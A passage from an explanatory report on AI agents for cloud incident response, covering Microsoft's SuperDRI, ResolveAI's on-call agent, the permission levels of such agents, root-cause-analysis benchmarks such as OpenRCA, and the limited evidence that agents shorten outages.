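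*GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by largely the same team, gives the algorithm and fuller results for what appears to be the same system. It describes two nested loops in which the agent searches the graph for a useful action, takes it, and searches again using what it has learned.

SuperDRI's graph includes workspace activation failures as a problem type. The following example is invented, but its steps follow the published algorithm. Customers in one region can no longer activate their database workspaces.

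1. The coordinating agent reads the ticket, writes a search phrase such as "workspace activation fails in one region" and decides to look for problem nodes.
2. A search tool finds the nodes closest in meaning and follows their links a few steps outwards. It returns a small part of the graph, which might contain expired credentials as a possible cause, along with the queries that engineers have used to check for them.
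3. A planning tool chooses several actions. If none of them fits, it suggests another hypothesis, and the search starts again from a different part of the graph.
4. A query agent turns each chosen check into a query in KQL, the language of Microsoft's telemetry database, Kusto. It fills in the region and time window, picks the right cluster of servers and adapts the query to the tables there. If the query fails or returns nothing, the agent corrects it and tries again.
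5. The query agent summarises the results for the coordinating agent. Suppose the credentials are valid but calls to storage began timing out just before activation failed. The next search starts from storage timeouts.
6. When the planner finds no further useful action, the model writes a report with its conclusion and recommended repair.

SuperDRI runs read-only queries with the permissions of the engineer who asked, so it cannot see anything that the engineer couldn't. The graph contains actions such as restarting a service, because engineers took them in past incidents, but suggesting a restart does not give SuperDRI permission to perform one.

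*GraphMind* adds a way for the graph to learn from the agent's own investigations. When the search tool reaches a node *u*, it chooses which link *e* to follow with probability

$$p(e) = \frac{[\log(1+\phi(e))]^{\alpha}}{\sum_{e' \in \mathcal{N}(u)} [\log(1+\phi(e'))]^{\alpha}}$$

φ(*e*) is the link's weight, which grows when a successful investigation uses it. The sum runs over all the links leading out of *u*, and α controls how strongly the tool prefers heavy links. With α = 1 and two links of weights 1 and 3, the tool chooses the heavier one two-thirds of the time, because log 4 is twice log 2. With α = 0, it chooses between them equally.

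A "successful" investigation here is one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A language model rates how useful the investigation was, a second measure reflects whether evidence supports it, and an engineer's rating takes precedence when there is one. The score doesn't include whether the service recovered, so a plausible but wrong path could gain weight if the model rated it highly and no engineer objected.

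SuperDRI "reaches mitigation" in more than 90% of 61 incidents that the team had kept out of the graph. *GraphMind* defines mitigation reach as finishing with a conclusive output instead of halting early, so a confident wrong answer counts as a success. *GraphMind* also reports that 3.8% of the agent's conclusions had no basis in the evidence it had gathered. The share was 42% when the team connected GitHub Copilot, a general-purpose agent, to the same graph without configuring it to search repeatedly, so the graph is evidently not enough without repeated searching.

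The field study is more informative. Over 12 weeks, Microsoft's on-call engineers held 143 conversations with the system during live incidents, and experts scored 62 of them. The agent reached a definitive root cause in 16 (26%), found useful evidence in another 44 (71%) and produced nothing usable in two. Zhu and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 97% gave actionable results. That is a fair count for an agent assisting an engineer, but the 26% is more relevant for an agent working alone, since someone still has to finish the diagnosis when it finds only useful evidence. The most common reason for poor results was that the graph had no record of a new service or a rare fault.

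### ResolveAI's agent answers the page

On 19 November 2026, ResolveAI launched Primary On-call, an agent that takes on the on-call engineer's usual job. It receives each page (an urgent alert meant to summon someone) before any person does. It investigates, then closes the alert, makes a repair if the team's policies permit it, or passes the problem and its findings to an engineer. After a repair, it monitors whether the recovery lasts. Business News This Week published the company's release, and all the figures that follow are ResolveAI's own.

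The company also introduced SRE-1, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to find the root causes of production alerts. ResolveAI started from a model whose weights anyone can download and trained it only with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. During training, ResolveAI restricted every tool to what it would have shown when the alert fired, so SRE-1 could not learn the answer from later data, such as logs written after the incident, which often reveal the cause.

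ResolveAI tested the model on 49 difficult live cases and ran each one five times, for a total of 245 investigations. Training raised the share that passed from 6.9% (about 17) to 38.8% (about 95), but about 150 still failed.

ResolveAI reports that an ensemble of five SRE-1 investigations matches the strongest general model it tested, at a lower cost. The release names neither that model nor the score they share. Running an investigation five times helps only if the runs make different mistakes and something can pick out the right answer. If each run had an independent 38.8% chance of success, at least one of the five would be right in 91% of cases:

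$$1 - (1 - 0.388)^5 \approx 0.91$$

But three or more of the five runs would be right in only about 30% of cases, so requiring a majority for the right answer would do worse than trusting a single run. The runs are also unlikely to be independent, because a case that misleads the model once, as the lost cache misled Claude, may well mislead it all five times.

A failed investigation does little harm if the agent detects the failure and pages an engineer, but if it closes the alert, the fault continues and no engineer is called. ResolveAI states that Primary On-call handles up to 80% of pages without escalating them. Suppose a team gets 100 pages, of which 30 are as hard as the test cases, and the agent closes 80. Only 70 pages are easier, so at least 10 of the closed pages must be hard. If the agent cannot tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones, about six of those 10 closures will rest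 on a wrong diagnosis at a 38.8% pass rate.

The real number could be much lower. Most pages may be easier than the test cases, some alerts are safe to close without a known cause, and Primary On-call is a complete system that has more to draw on than one run of SRE-1. ResolveAI also claims "up to 95%" root-cause accuracy for Primary On-call, but "up to" describes the best result, and the release does not break the figure down by difficulty. Even if accuracy were 95% across the 80 closed pages, four would have a wrong diagnosis. ResolveAI does not publish the share of closed alerts that should have gone to a person, which would be the most useful figure for a buyer.

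The company does offer a cautious way to start, in which the agent works alongside the on-call rotation and records what it would have done, while engineers grade its decisions. The agent then takes over only the alert rules on which its decisions were good enough. An architect at Salesforce reports that in the first weeks of such a trial, the agent closed more than 70% of the team's paging alerts with high accuracy. Such a trial is better evidence than a general benchmark because it uses the team's own systems. But an alert rule describes only a symptom, so a "checkout is slow" alert that had a harmless cause 50 times may have a serious one the next time.

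ResolveAI keeps the paging system's timeouts as a backup. The timeouts can call an engineer if the agent fails to respond, but they won't help if the agent responds promptly and wrongly closes the alert.

The table places these agents on Zhao and colleagues' five-level scale. L4 covers only reversible actions. Microsoft's Autonomous mode does not check whether an action is reversible, so it fits L4 only if the customer's permissions rule out irreversible changes.

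| Agent and setting | Level | What it may do without a new human decision | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDRI | L2 | Run read-only queries and recommend a repair | Those of the engineer who asked |
| AWS DevOps Agent, actions switched off (default) | L2 | Investigate and write a repair plan | A read-only role in the customer's account |
| AWS DevOps Agent, actions switched on | L3 | Investigate; every directed action needs approval | The action role, narrowed to the approved operation |
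| Azure SRE Agent, Review | L3 | Investigate and send messages; infrastructure changes need approval | Its managed identity, or an administrator's by consent |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous | L4, if limited to reversible changes | Run any permitted *az* command except deletions and Key Vault commands | Its managed identity |
| NeuBird Incident Command | L3 or L4, depending on the customer's policy | Coordinate the response and roll out patches the policy allows | Those the customer's policies set |
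| ResolveAI Primary On-call, trial period | L2 | Investigate and record the decision it would have made | Those the team grants |
| ResolveAI Primary On-call, live | L4, if limited to reversible changes | Close alerts and make repairs within the approved scope | Those the team grants |

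## How often agents find the true cause in tests

ResolveAI's SRE-1 passed 38.8% of its investigations, but outsiders cannot rerun the cases. Academic groups have built public tests of the same skill from incidents whose causes they already know. Top scores on the best-known test have risen from 11% in early 2025 to about 45%. Scores on its successor depend heavily on whether an agent must name one cause or all of them.

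### Breaking a system on purpose

Most of these tests start with fault injection. Researchers run a demonstration application, such as a hotel-booking site made of many small services, and send it artificial traffic. Then they use a tool to break something, for example by killing a program or overloading a processor. The tool records what it broke and when, and this record becomes the answer key. Other tests replay a past failure and use the engineers' findings as the answer key.

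The agent gets a frozen copy of the telemetry, so it can't restart a service and see whether that helps. In *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a public set of 500 cases, each case has metrics, logs and traces from before and during the fault, so the agent can compare the two periods. The agent searches the files with database queries or small programs and submits an answer, which software compares with the answer key.

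An agent's score depends as much on the marking rule as on the cases. Suppose the payment service ran out of memory at 14:05. A lenient test would accept an answer that named only the payment service. The first OpenRCA test requires a time, a component and a reason, according to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), so an agent that named the payment service but blamed its processor would get no point.

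### The first OpenRCA, from 11% to about 45%

Microsoft's *OpenRCA*, built with two Chinese universities, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and over 68 GB of telemetry. When it came out in January 2025, the best entry, RCA-Agent, solved 38 of the cases (11.34%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, it solved 30. RCA-Agent uses one instance of the model to plan the investigation without seeing the data and another to write and run the code.

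Those results are now out of date. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest scores for off-the-shelf agents come from *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models inside Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent. GPT-5.5 reached 44.9% and GLM-5.2 reached 46.1%. The tests appear to have used only a held-out part of the cases, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025.

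Better models seem to explain most of the rise. Inside the old RCA-Agent, GPT-5.5 scored 31.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 36.8%, about three times the 2025 record. Moving them to Codex, a general agent, added 13 and 9 points respectively. But the move did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 26% with either agent, and DeepSeek-V4 scored 28.0% in RCA-Agent but 20.2% in the general agent.

Huang and colleagues describe one of the failures in detail. Responses in a telecom system had slowed at around 02:15. The agent found the right time window but attributed the slowdown to network errors on one host because that counter showed the largest jump, although it is always noisy under load. The real cause was a container (a packaged program with its own share of a machine) that had run out of processor capacity. The container's reading had risen only modestly, but it had started near zero.

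A standard statistical correction divides each jump by the amount the metric normally varies:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*x* is the reading during the incident, μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread. In an invented example, the error counter averages 400 with a standard deviation of 200 and jumps to 1,000, so its *z* is 3. The container's processor reading averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and rises to 21, so its *z* is 40. The agent in effect compared the raw jumps, 600 and 20.

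Huang and colleagues attribute the mistake to missing knowledge of the system, such as which counters are noisy. An engineer who had worked there for a year would have ignored this counter. But the agent could have checked telemetry from earlier busy periods, which would probably have shown the noise too.

### One cause, a causal path, or every cause

In June 2026, Fang, Yang and colleagues published *OpenRCA 2.0*, which labels both the root cause and the steps from it to the symptom. They argue that an answer key with only the root cause lets an agent succeed by matching patterns.

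Test designers trace how a failure spread by starting from the fault they injected. If they slowed down one service, they check whether the services that call it slowed down next, then the callers of those, until they reach the symptom that users would notice. This is easier than working backwards from a symptom such as a slow front page, which can have many explanations, because the designers already know what they broke and only have to confirm where its effects went.

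*OpenRCA2 v1* takes 314 cases from a train-ticket application, 132 from a hotel-booking site and 54 from a demonstration web shop. The longest causal path in a case typically runs through three services, and at most nine.

One of the hotel cases has faults in two services, called geo and profile. In a simplified version, geo finds hotels near a given place and profile stores their descriptions. The front page calls a search service, which calls geo. The front page also calls profile directly. Both faults slow the front page, by these routes:

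- geo → search → front page
- profile → front page

Let $R^*$ be the set of true causes, here geo and profile, and $R$ the set the agent names. The most lenient measure requires only that the two sets overlap, $R \cap R^* \neq \varnothing$. The second also requires a verified causal path from a correctly named service to the symptom. The strictest requires the two sets to be identical, $R = R^*$.

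| The agent's answer | At least one correct cause | Verified path for it | Exact set of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo slowed profile, which slowed the front page | Yes | No | No |
| Geo slowed search, which slowed the front page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geo, profile and search are all faulty, with the correct route for geo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geo and profile are faulty, each with its correct route | Yes | Yes | Yes |

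Across 11 leading models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases on average. They gave a verified path from a correct service to the symptom in 61.5% of cases and named the exact set of faulty services in 20.7%. Agents therefore failed to connect the service to the symptom correctly in about a fifth of the cases where they named a correct one. In 55.3% of all cases, they named a correct service but either missed another or included a healthy one.

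As with SuperDRI, the lenient figure is the relevant one for an agent that assists an engineer, and the strict figure is the relevant one for an agent that makes repairs itself. If an agent making repairs fixes only geo, the front page stays slow. If it wrongly lists search as a cause, it may restart a service that was working. The strict figure of 20.7% is harsh in that an answer with one extra service scores zero, the same as a complete miss. It is also an average across 11 models, so the best of them may do considerably better.

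Agents sometimes reach correct answers through bad reasoning in programming too. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on faulty data, cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful bug fixes, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work.

### Where investigations go wrong

An agent may miss the cause because it reasoned badly, wrote a faulty query or overlooked a file. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the reasoning by processing the data in advance. Their software reduced the telemetry to a list of alerts for anomalies such as metrics more than three standard deviations from normal, rare log messages and unusually slow calls. The agent also had a map of the system and simple tools to look up components and their neighbours. It had to give a reason each time it used a tool.

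Researchers ran six openly available models on cases from OpenRCA and another data set, GAIA. Some agents alternated between thinking and looking things up, while others planned the whole investigation first and revised the plan as they went. As a baseline, the models also answered in one pass without tools. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

In "Stalled, Biased, and Confused", Riddell and colleagues sorted the agents' reasoning errors into 16 types. A language model then labelled the errors in each run, and people rated its judgements. Some types predicted whether the final answer would be right. The agents made these errors even with the data already prepared, so better search tools alone will not remove them. However, the alerts were a simplification and may have left out evidence that a careful investigator would have wanted.

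Stronger models can make the same kinds of mistakes as weaker ones. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found twelve types of failure. The most common types persisted in the stronger models, and better prompts alone did not fix them. This is compatible with the rise in OpenRCA scores, since stronger models can make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

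In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked how agents worked through the telemetry. They ran nine agent programs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus on 500 injected faults, then reran one program with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 5,000 investigations in all. Four of the programs were general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, and five were built to find root causes. Several of the researchers also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, so the two studies are not independent.

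Each agent had to draw the path by which the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared this drawing with a path they had checked by hand, using two scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Node F1} = \frac{2|V \cap V^*|}{|V| + |V^*|}, \qquad \text{Edge F1} = \frac{2|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}$$

*V* is the set of services in the agent's drawing and *E* is the set of arrows between them. The starred sets are those in the true drawing, which has four services and three arrows in the hotel example. Suppose the agent draws geo, search and the front page, with arrows from geo and from search to the front page. It has three of the four services and no wrong ones, so its Node F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. Only the arrow from search is correct, so its Edge F1 is 2/5, or 0.4.

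The agents were better at finding which services a fault had reached than at working out how it had spread between them, even when they named the correct source. Accuracy also fell as the causal chain grew longer.

The researchers then examined how the four general-purpose agents, which all queried the same database, carried out their investigations. In successful investigations, the agent used what it had just found to choose its next query, while in failed ones it moved to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. One agent reached the faulty service at step 37, left at step 40 without checking its metrics, then returned to the service with the symptom and blamed it.

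This agent omitted decisive evidence, one of three families of error in the study. Another is misinterpreted evidence, which would include the noisy error counter and the lost cache that Claude kept mistaking for a rush of users. The third is unsupported reasoning, where the agent draws a conclusion its evidence does not justify.

To see whether the errors could be prevented, Lu and colleagues added two checks to existing agents, one that ties claims to evidence and one that verifies the diagnosis. On two other benchmarks, the share of cases where the agent named a correct service first rose in every configuration, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The mix of errors depended more on the agent program than on the model inside it, so a company that switches to a newer model may still see many of the same kinds of errors.

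### Free investigation and written procedures

An obvious remedy for agents that drift is to give them a procedure. In *Flow-of-Action* (2025), a main agent followed standard operating procedures, which are much like runbooks, and chose from a limited set of suitable actions, with help from several other agents. Localisation accuracy was 64.01%, up from 35.50% with a plain agent loop. The procedures were only one part of this design, so the improvement cannot be credited to them alone.

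Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared five published agents with three simple set-ups on 90 cases from eight public data sets. In the simplest set-up, the model received a package of evidence and answered in a single call. In the second, it wrote database queries in a loop. The third was Codex with a task description and six rules, one of which forbade it from working out which data set the case came from.

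All eight methods ran on three mid-priced models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. On average, the simple set-ups ranked a correct component first in 65% to 77% of cases, while the published agents did so in 16% to 53%. A statistical rule that ranks components by how far their metrics deviate from normal scored 38.9%, higher than two of the published agents. Random guessing would have scored 5.5%.

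Bi and colleagues also ran the simple set-ups on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Sol, Astra and the cheaper DeepSeek model scored between 74% and 87%. Letting a model reason for longer changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points and took up to seven times as long.

In one case, a shopping-cart service could not reach the inventory service. Log messages about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it, while successful stock lookups fell from 3,205 to zero. A model that received this evidence in a single call named inventory as the cause. The Flow-of-Action agent can choose only among the steps in its procedures, so it never receives such messages if the procedure it selects has no step for reading logs.

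Flow-of-Action was still the best of the published agents, at about 53%. On the 17 cases with the fullest telemetry, it tied with Codex at 70.6%. Its code was never released, so Bi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its paper, and the original might do better.

The age of the models helps explain why the two results differ. Flow-of-Action dates from February 2025, when the best score on OpenRCA was 11%, and a procedure could supply the planning that models then lacked. The 2026 models plan much better by themselves, so they gain less from the guidance, while the restrictions still hold them back.

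The procedures also have to fit the system. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) point out in *ARGUS* that Flow-of-Action's tools and procedures are tied to one deployment. Engineers who know a system can write good steps for the faults they expect there. But the 90 cases came from nine systems, and a procedure written for one will often leave out a step that another needs. The 64.01% also can't be compared with the OpenRCA scores, because *Flow-of-Action* reports no result on that test.

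Both results are consistent with operational knowledge being useful to a strong model. Huang and colleagues gave general agents notes, tools and workflows learned from past incidents on the same system, and average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. The agents could consult this material but were not limited to it. *EviRCA* extracts evidence by a fixed procedure but leaves the reasoning to the model.

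ARGUS, a read-only agent for Kubernetes, combines the two approaches. It puts relevant runbooks in the model's instructions and lets the model choose its queries, but rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence required for that type of alert. It named the correct cause for all ten injected faults, though ten cases are too few to establish its accuracy. The six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed trusted its diagnoses more than its suggested repairs. The design is still sensible, because a runbook should guide the agent's search without preventing it from reading logs that the runbook omits.

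### What injected faults leave out

A test can be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the most advanced methods on four widely used benchmarks. In most cases, the broken service showed the strongest symptom, so methods had little need to follow a causal chain. Bi and colleagues mention audits in which methods that ignored the telemetry scored well on some data sets, apparently because some answers are good guesses regardless of the evidence.

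Results also vary widely between tests. In *RCA Bench*, from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, models must find the code change that broke a system. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon get all 36 scenarios right. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which also tests diagnosis on Kubernetes, Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47%. In *ORCA-Bench*, a set of 1,079 incidents that Traversal built with researchers at Columbia and Cornell Tech, the best models identify the cause only 25% of the time. Traversal sells its own agent and benefits if general models look unready, but its test also gives models more to search through than most tests do.

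Even within one benchmark, an overall score may be a poor guide for a particular company. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audited three families of tests covering 11 systems. As its title indicates, the method with the best overall score is not always the best for a given system.

Researchers also discard cases they cannot grade fairly. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, most often because the system was already misbehaving before the fault (69 cases) or because the telemetry contained no evidence of the fault (56). On-call engineers cannot exclude such incidents. They also have to work out when the trouble began, whereas each of the 90 test cases comes with that period already identified.

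An injected fault has a shallow cause by design. If a tool overloads a processor, "the processor is overloaded" is the complete answer. In a real incident, the engineer would then ask which release or customer had caused the overload. In *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, Traversal criticizes the first OpenRCA for having no record of deployments or configuration changes. Without that record, an agent may be able to name the failing component but not the root cause.

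Zhao and colleagues therefore treat benchmark results as evidence of which method is more accurate, not of how an agent behaves in failures that occur naturally. Replaying real incidents gives more realistic cases, but in their view it still involves hindsight, because whoever assembles a replay already knows how the incident ended. That knowledge can affect which incidents and telemetry they include.

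Frozen telemetry can also make an investigator look worse, because the investigator can't try a repair and see whether it works. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud provider who saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it restored the service. A benchmark would have scored the engineer's first answer zero and ended there, whereas in production the failed repair exposed the mistake after another half-hour of disruption.

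## Do agents shorten outages? The measured evidence

A correct diagnosis shortens an outage only if engineers receive it before they find the cause themselves, believe it, and have a repair that works. Tests on recorded telemetry measure none of these conditions. Finding out whether agents help requires comparing incidents in which engineers had an agent with similar incidents in which they did not.

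Such comparisons are rare. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey also supplied the five levels of authority, graded the evidence behind 22 systems built on language models. They found no controlled evidence that any of them improves outcomes in production.

### Five grades of evidence

The grade depends on the most demanding evaluation a system has gone through, not on how capable it is. The table applies the grades to a hypothetical agent that rolls back faulty releases of the payment service.

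| Grade | Evaluation | What a good result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | None, only a design | Someone could build the agent |
| E1, benchmark | Public or constructed data, including injected faults | It picks the faulty release more often than other methods do on the same test |
| E2, production replay | Past incidents from a real company, analysed offline | It picks the right release in realistic cases, though the testers already know how each one ended |
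| E3, deployment or user study | Engineers use the agent, or it works alongside them | People use it |
| E4, controlled outcome | A planned comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | Outages are shorter with the agent than without it, at a known cost in side effects |

A vendor's statement that its agent runs in production is therefore E3 evidence at best, and only for the component that runs there. RCACopilot, one of the systems in the audit, has a data collector that engineers use in production. Its developers tested the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents, so the collector's deployment does not raise the evidence grade for the diagnoses.

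Of the 22 systems, 14 only give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes. Twelve have some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. The evidence is weaker for systems with more authority, because a company that tests an agent's repairs in production exposes its users to the agent's mistakes. Of the two systems with write access, Nissist has a user study and STRATUS has only benchmark results.

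The audit omits most commercial agents because Zhao and colleagues stopped searching in August 2026 and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. AWS or ResolveAI may have run controlled comparisons without publishing them. Buyers can't check unpublished results, so for now they can rely only on the published record.

### Narya, a controlled result from before the agents

Zhao and colleagues found one E4 result in the wider literature, for Narya, a Microsoft service that tries to prevent failures of the physical machines in Azure. The result doesn't involve a language model. Each physical machine runs several virtual machines (VMs), the simulated computers that customers rent, so one failure can interrupt many customers.

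*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which machines will soon fail. It uses 51 rules written by experts, such as flagging a machine that has two internal processor errors within 30 days, and a machine-learning model that predicts failures over the next seven days. About 79% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about 51% of the failures.

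Because a fifth of the warnings were wrong, the response had to be fairly harmless on a healthy machine. Narya chooses from a short list of actions and a few fixed combinations of them. It can do nothing, steer new VMs elsewhere, block new VMs, move running VMs to another machine, reload the machine's operating system while preserving the VMs, or send the machine for diagnosis.

Microsoft ran experiments to find out which action worked best. For each type of warning, Narya assigned machines to actions using a hash, a formula that turned the machine's identifier and the experiment's name into an effectively random number. A machine that triggered the same warning again kept its action, because both warnings probably had the same underlying fault. Narya then counted interruptions, typically for 10 to 30 days. It started counting when it chose an action rather than when it carried the action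 out, so that failures during the wait for a slow action counted against that action.

The main measure was the annual interruption rate,

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{VM interruptions during } T}{\text{total VM lifetime during } T \text{, in days}} \times 365 \times 100$$

which is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year. An interruption here mainly means a reboot or a loss of contact. Across nine experiments, the rate was about 26% lower than under the fixed policy Microsoft had used before. In some of the experiments, Narya gradually sent more machines to whichever action was doing better.

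The 26% comes from March 2020, and the monthly savings mostly varied between 20% and 40%. Zhao and colleagues describe the comparison as lasting fifteen months, but that is how long Narya had been running when Levy and colleagues published. The result is still strong, because the random assignment rules out most other explanations and Microsoft had tuned the old policy for years. However, it shows that Narya prevented interruptions, not that it shortened them. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a successor that began operating in 2024 further cut reboots by over 36%.

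The experiments also corrected the engineers' expectations. Moving VMs off machines with one disk-controller error took months to show a statistically significant benefit, because many of the machines failed before the VMs could be moved. It had seemed an obvious remedy because 85% of machines failed within seven days of the error. Reloading the operating system, which had looked promising for the same error in offline tests, failed on all 51 machines where Narya tried it because they did not meet its preconditions. Most of the evidence for language-model agents comes from similar offline tests.

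### Nissist: 20 engineers and five incidents

An, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested Nissist, a system that works from Microsoft's troubleshooting guides, the company's version of runbooks. A language model splits the guides into steps and records which step follows each result. During an incident, Nissist finds the step that fits, carries it out if it has the software to do so, and otherwise gives it to the engineer. In the paper's example, two services have lost their connection. Nissist queries the network readings, finds that most are zero, and then checks whether other groups of servers have the same problem.

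Twenty on-call engineers, some newly hired, each worked through the same five incidents. They solved some with Nissist and some by hand, with half of the engineers using Nissist on each incident. This is a better design than comparing different sets of incidents, because Nissist can't be given only the easy ones.

Nissist cut the time to mitigation by 98.93% on the simple incidents and 94.85% on the hard ones. It completed 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human help. An and colleagues do not give the actual times. If a simple incident took 30 minutes by hand, a 98.93% cut would reduce that to 19 seconds. Few production systems restart and recover that quickly, so the experiment probably timed how fast people found and followed the right guide, not how fast the service recovered.

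That is still useful, since a tired engineer can lose a lot of time in badly organised documents. But five incidents are too few to represent a company's outages, however many engineers attempt them. The study also did not measure what happens when Nissist carries out the wrong step on a live system.

### Meta's Diviner

No randomised trial from 2026 seems to exist. The closest is a comparison in *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared after the survey's search ended. Diviner is an agent that investigates failures in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems. It only advises engineers, who decide on every repair. It has supported several thousand incidents. Half of its completed investigations finish within about 15 minutes, and in a more recent sample it typically offered a first useful hypothesis after seven minutes.

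For groups of incidents where Meta's experts had written diagnostic procedures for Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter with the agent (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Without these procedures, the difference was between zero and 10%. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that local knowledge matters. Consistent with this, other researchers measured gains when they gave general agents notes from past incidents.

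The confidence interval accounts only for random variation. The incidents were not randomly assigned, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in adoption, staffing, monitoring or the mix of incidents may also have contributed to the 52%.

The assisted incidents may have been more urgent. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate, because engineers often left them open. If Meta's engineers use Diviner mainly on incidents they are actively working to fix, more of the neglected incidents will be in the unassisted group, and Diviner will appear to speed up mitigation even if it has no effect.

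When experts wrote down their checks for Diviner, they may also have made the work easier for people. An and colleagues looked at around 1,000 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that engineers took 60% less time on average when a troubleshooting guide existed. That comparison is biased, however, because teams write guides for problems they already understand.

A rough calculation also suggests that the agent's diagnoses did not produce the whole effect. Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and gave at least a useful direction in 60%. Suppose all incidents had been equally long and Diviner had helped only in that 60%. To bring the average down by 52%, those incidents would have had to become 87% shorter:

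$$\frac{0.52}{0.60} \approx 0.87$$

That would be remarkable, because the measured time also includes coordination and the repair itself. The calculation is crude, since Diviner may do better where experts have written procedures for it. Even so, some of the improvement probably came from something else.

Meta also ran a controlled test on past incidents. It gave the same Claude model the same alerts, once as a plain agent and once inside Diviner. The Diviner version scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause and finished 52% faster. This second 52% refers to the agent's running time, not the length of outages. The test shows that Diviner investigates better than a plain agent, but it included no comparison group of engineers working without an agent.

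Diviner probably saves time at Meta, though how much is still unclear. The difference is large, and a useful hypothesis after seven minutes is early enough to help in many incidents.

### Time saved, according to vendors

New Relic's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) states that customers who used its AI features resolved issues about 25% faster in 2025 than customers who did not. New Relic sells these features and made the comparison itself, using its own platform's records.

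New Relic compared two different groups of customers, rather than the same customers before and after they switched the features on. At its peak, the AI group averaged 453 software deployments a day and the other group 87. New Relic presents this difference as a benefit of AI, but it may equally mean that large, active engineering teams are more likely to adopt AI features. Such teams might close issues quickly anyway. New Relic acknowledges that architecture, team maturity and incident processes influence the results.

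The measure is also a problem, because New Relic calculates how long an issue stays open, and an issue is a group of related alerts that may never have affected a user. One of the AI features does the grouping, so it can change the average without changing how long outages last. Suppose one outage sets off four alerts that stay open for 60, 20, 20 and 20 minutes. The average is 30 minutes if each alert counts as a separate issue, but 60 if they are grouped into one. In other cases, grouping could lower the average.

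New Relic also uses "AI" broadly, to include machine learning and fixed rules as well as language models, so the 25% is weak evidence about agents. A heading in its press release, "Resolving issues nearly 2x faster with AI" (New Relic, 2026), matches only the figures for May 2025, when issues averaged 26.75 minutes in the AI group and 50.23 in the other.

Claims about engineering hours saved are even harder to check. The company has to subtract the hours its engineers spent from the hours they would have spent without the agent, which can only be estimated. Anthropic's statement that Claude solved a two-to-three-day problem in two hours depends on such an estimate. If an engineer overestimates the manual work by 50%, the saving is overstated by more than 50%. The total hours claimed also grow with every investigation the agent runs, including those that no engineer would have bothered with.

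An agent can reduce engineers' work and the length of an outage by different amounts. At Meta, incidents were 52% shorter with Diviner, but the engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was only about 15% lower. An agent can also save work without shortening an outage, for example by writing status updates while the engineers wait for a database to restart.

### How the average can mislead

Most of these claims are about an average time per incident, such as mean time to recovery (MTTR). An average depends on which incidents a company counts, and an agent can change which ones get counted.

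In an invented example, a company has 90 easy incidents a month that last 10 minutes each, and 10 hard ones that last two hours each. It then introduces an agent, which fixes 80 of the easy problems within a minute, before anyone opens an incident. The agent also helps engineers resolve the other 10 easy ones in eight minutes each and the hard ones in 90 minutes each.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
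|---|---|---|
| Easy problems fixed before anyone opens an incident | 0 | 80, at 1 minute each |
| Easy incidents | 90, at 10 minutes each | 10, at 8 minutes each |
| Hard incidents | 10, at 120 minutes each | 10, at 90 minutes each |
| Mean time to recovery | 2,100 ÷ 100 = 21 minutes | 980 ÷ 20 = 49 minutes |
| Total disruption | 2,100 minutes | 1,060 minutes |

Every problem got shorter and total disruption halved, but MTTR more than doubled, so a manager who looked only at that average would switch the agent off.

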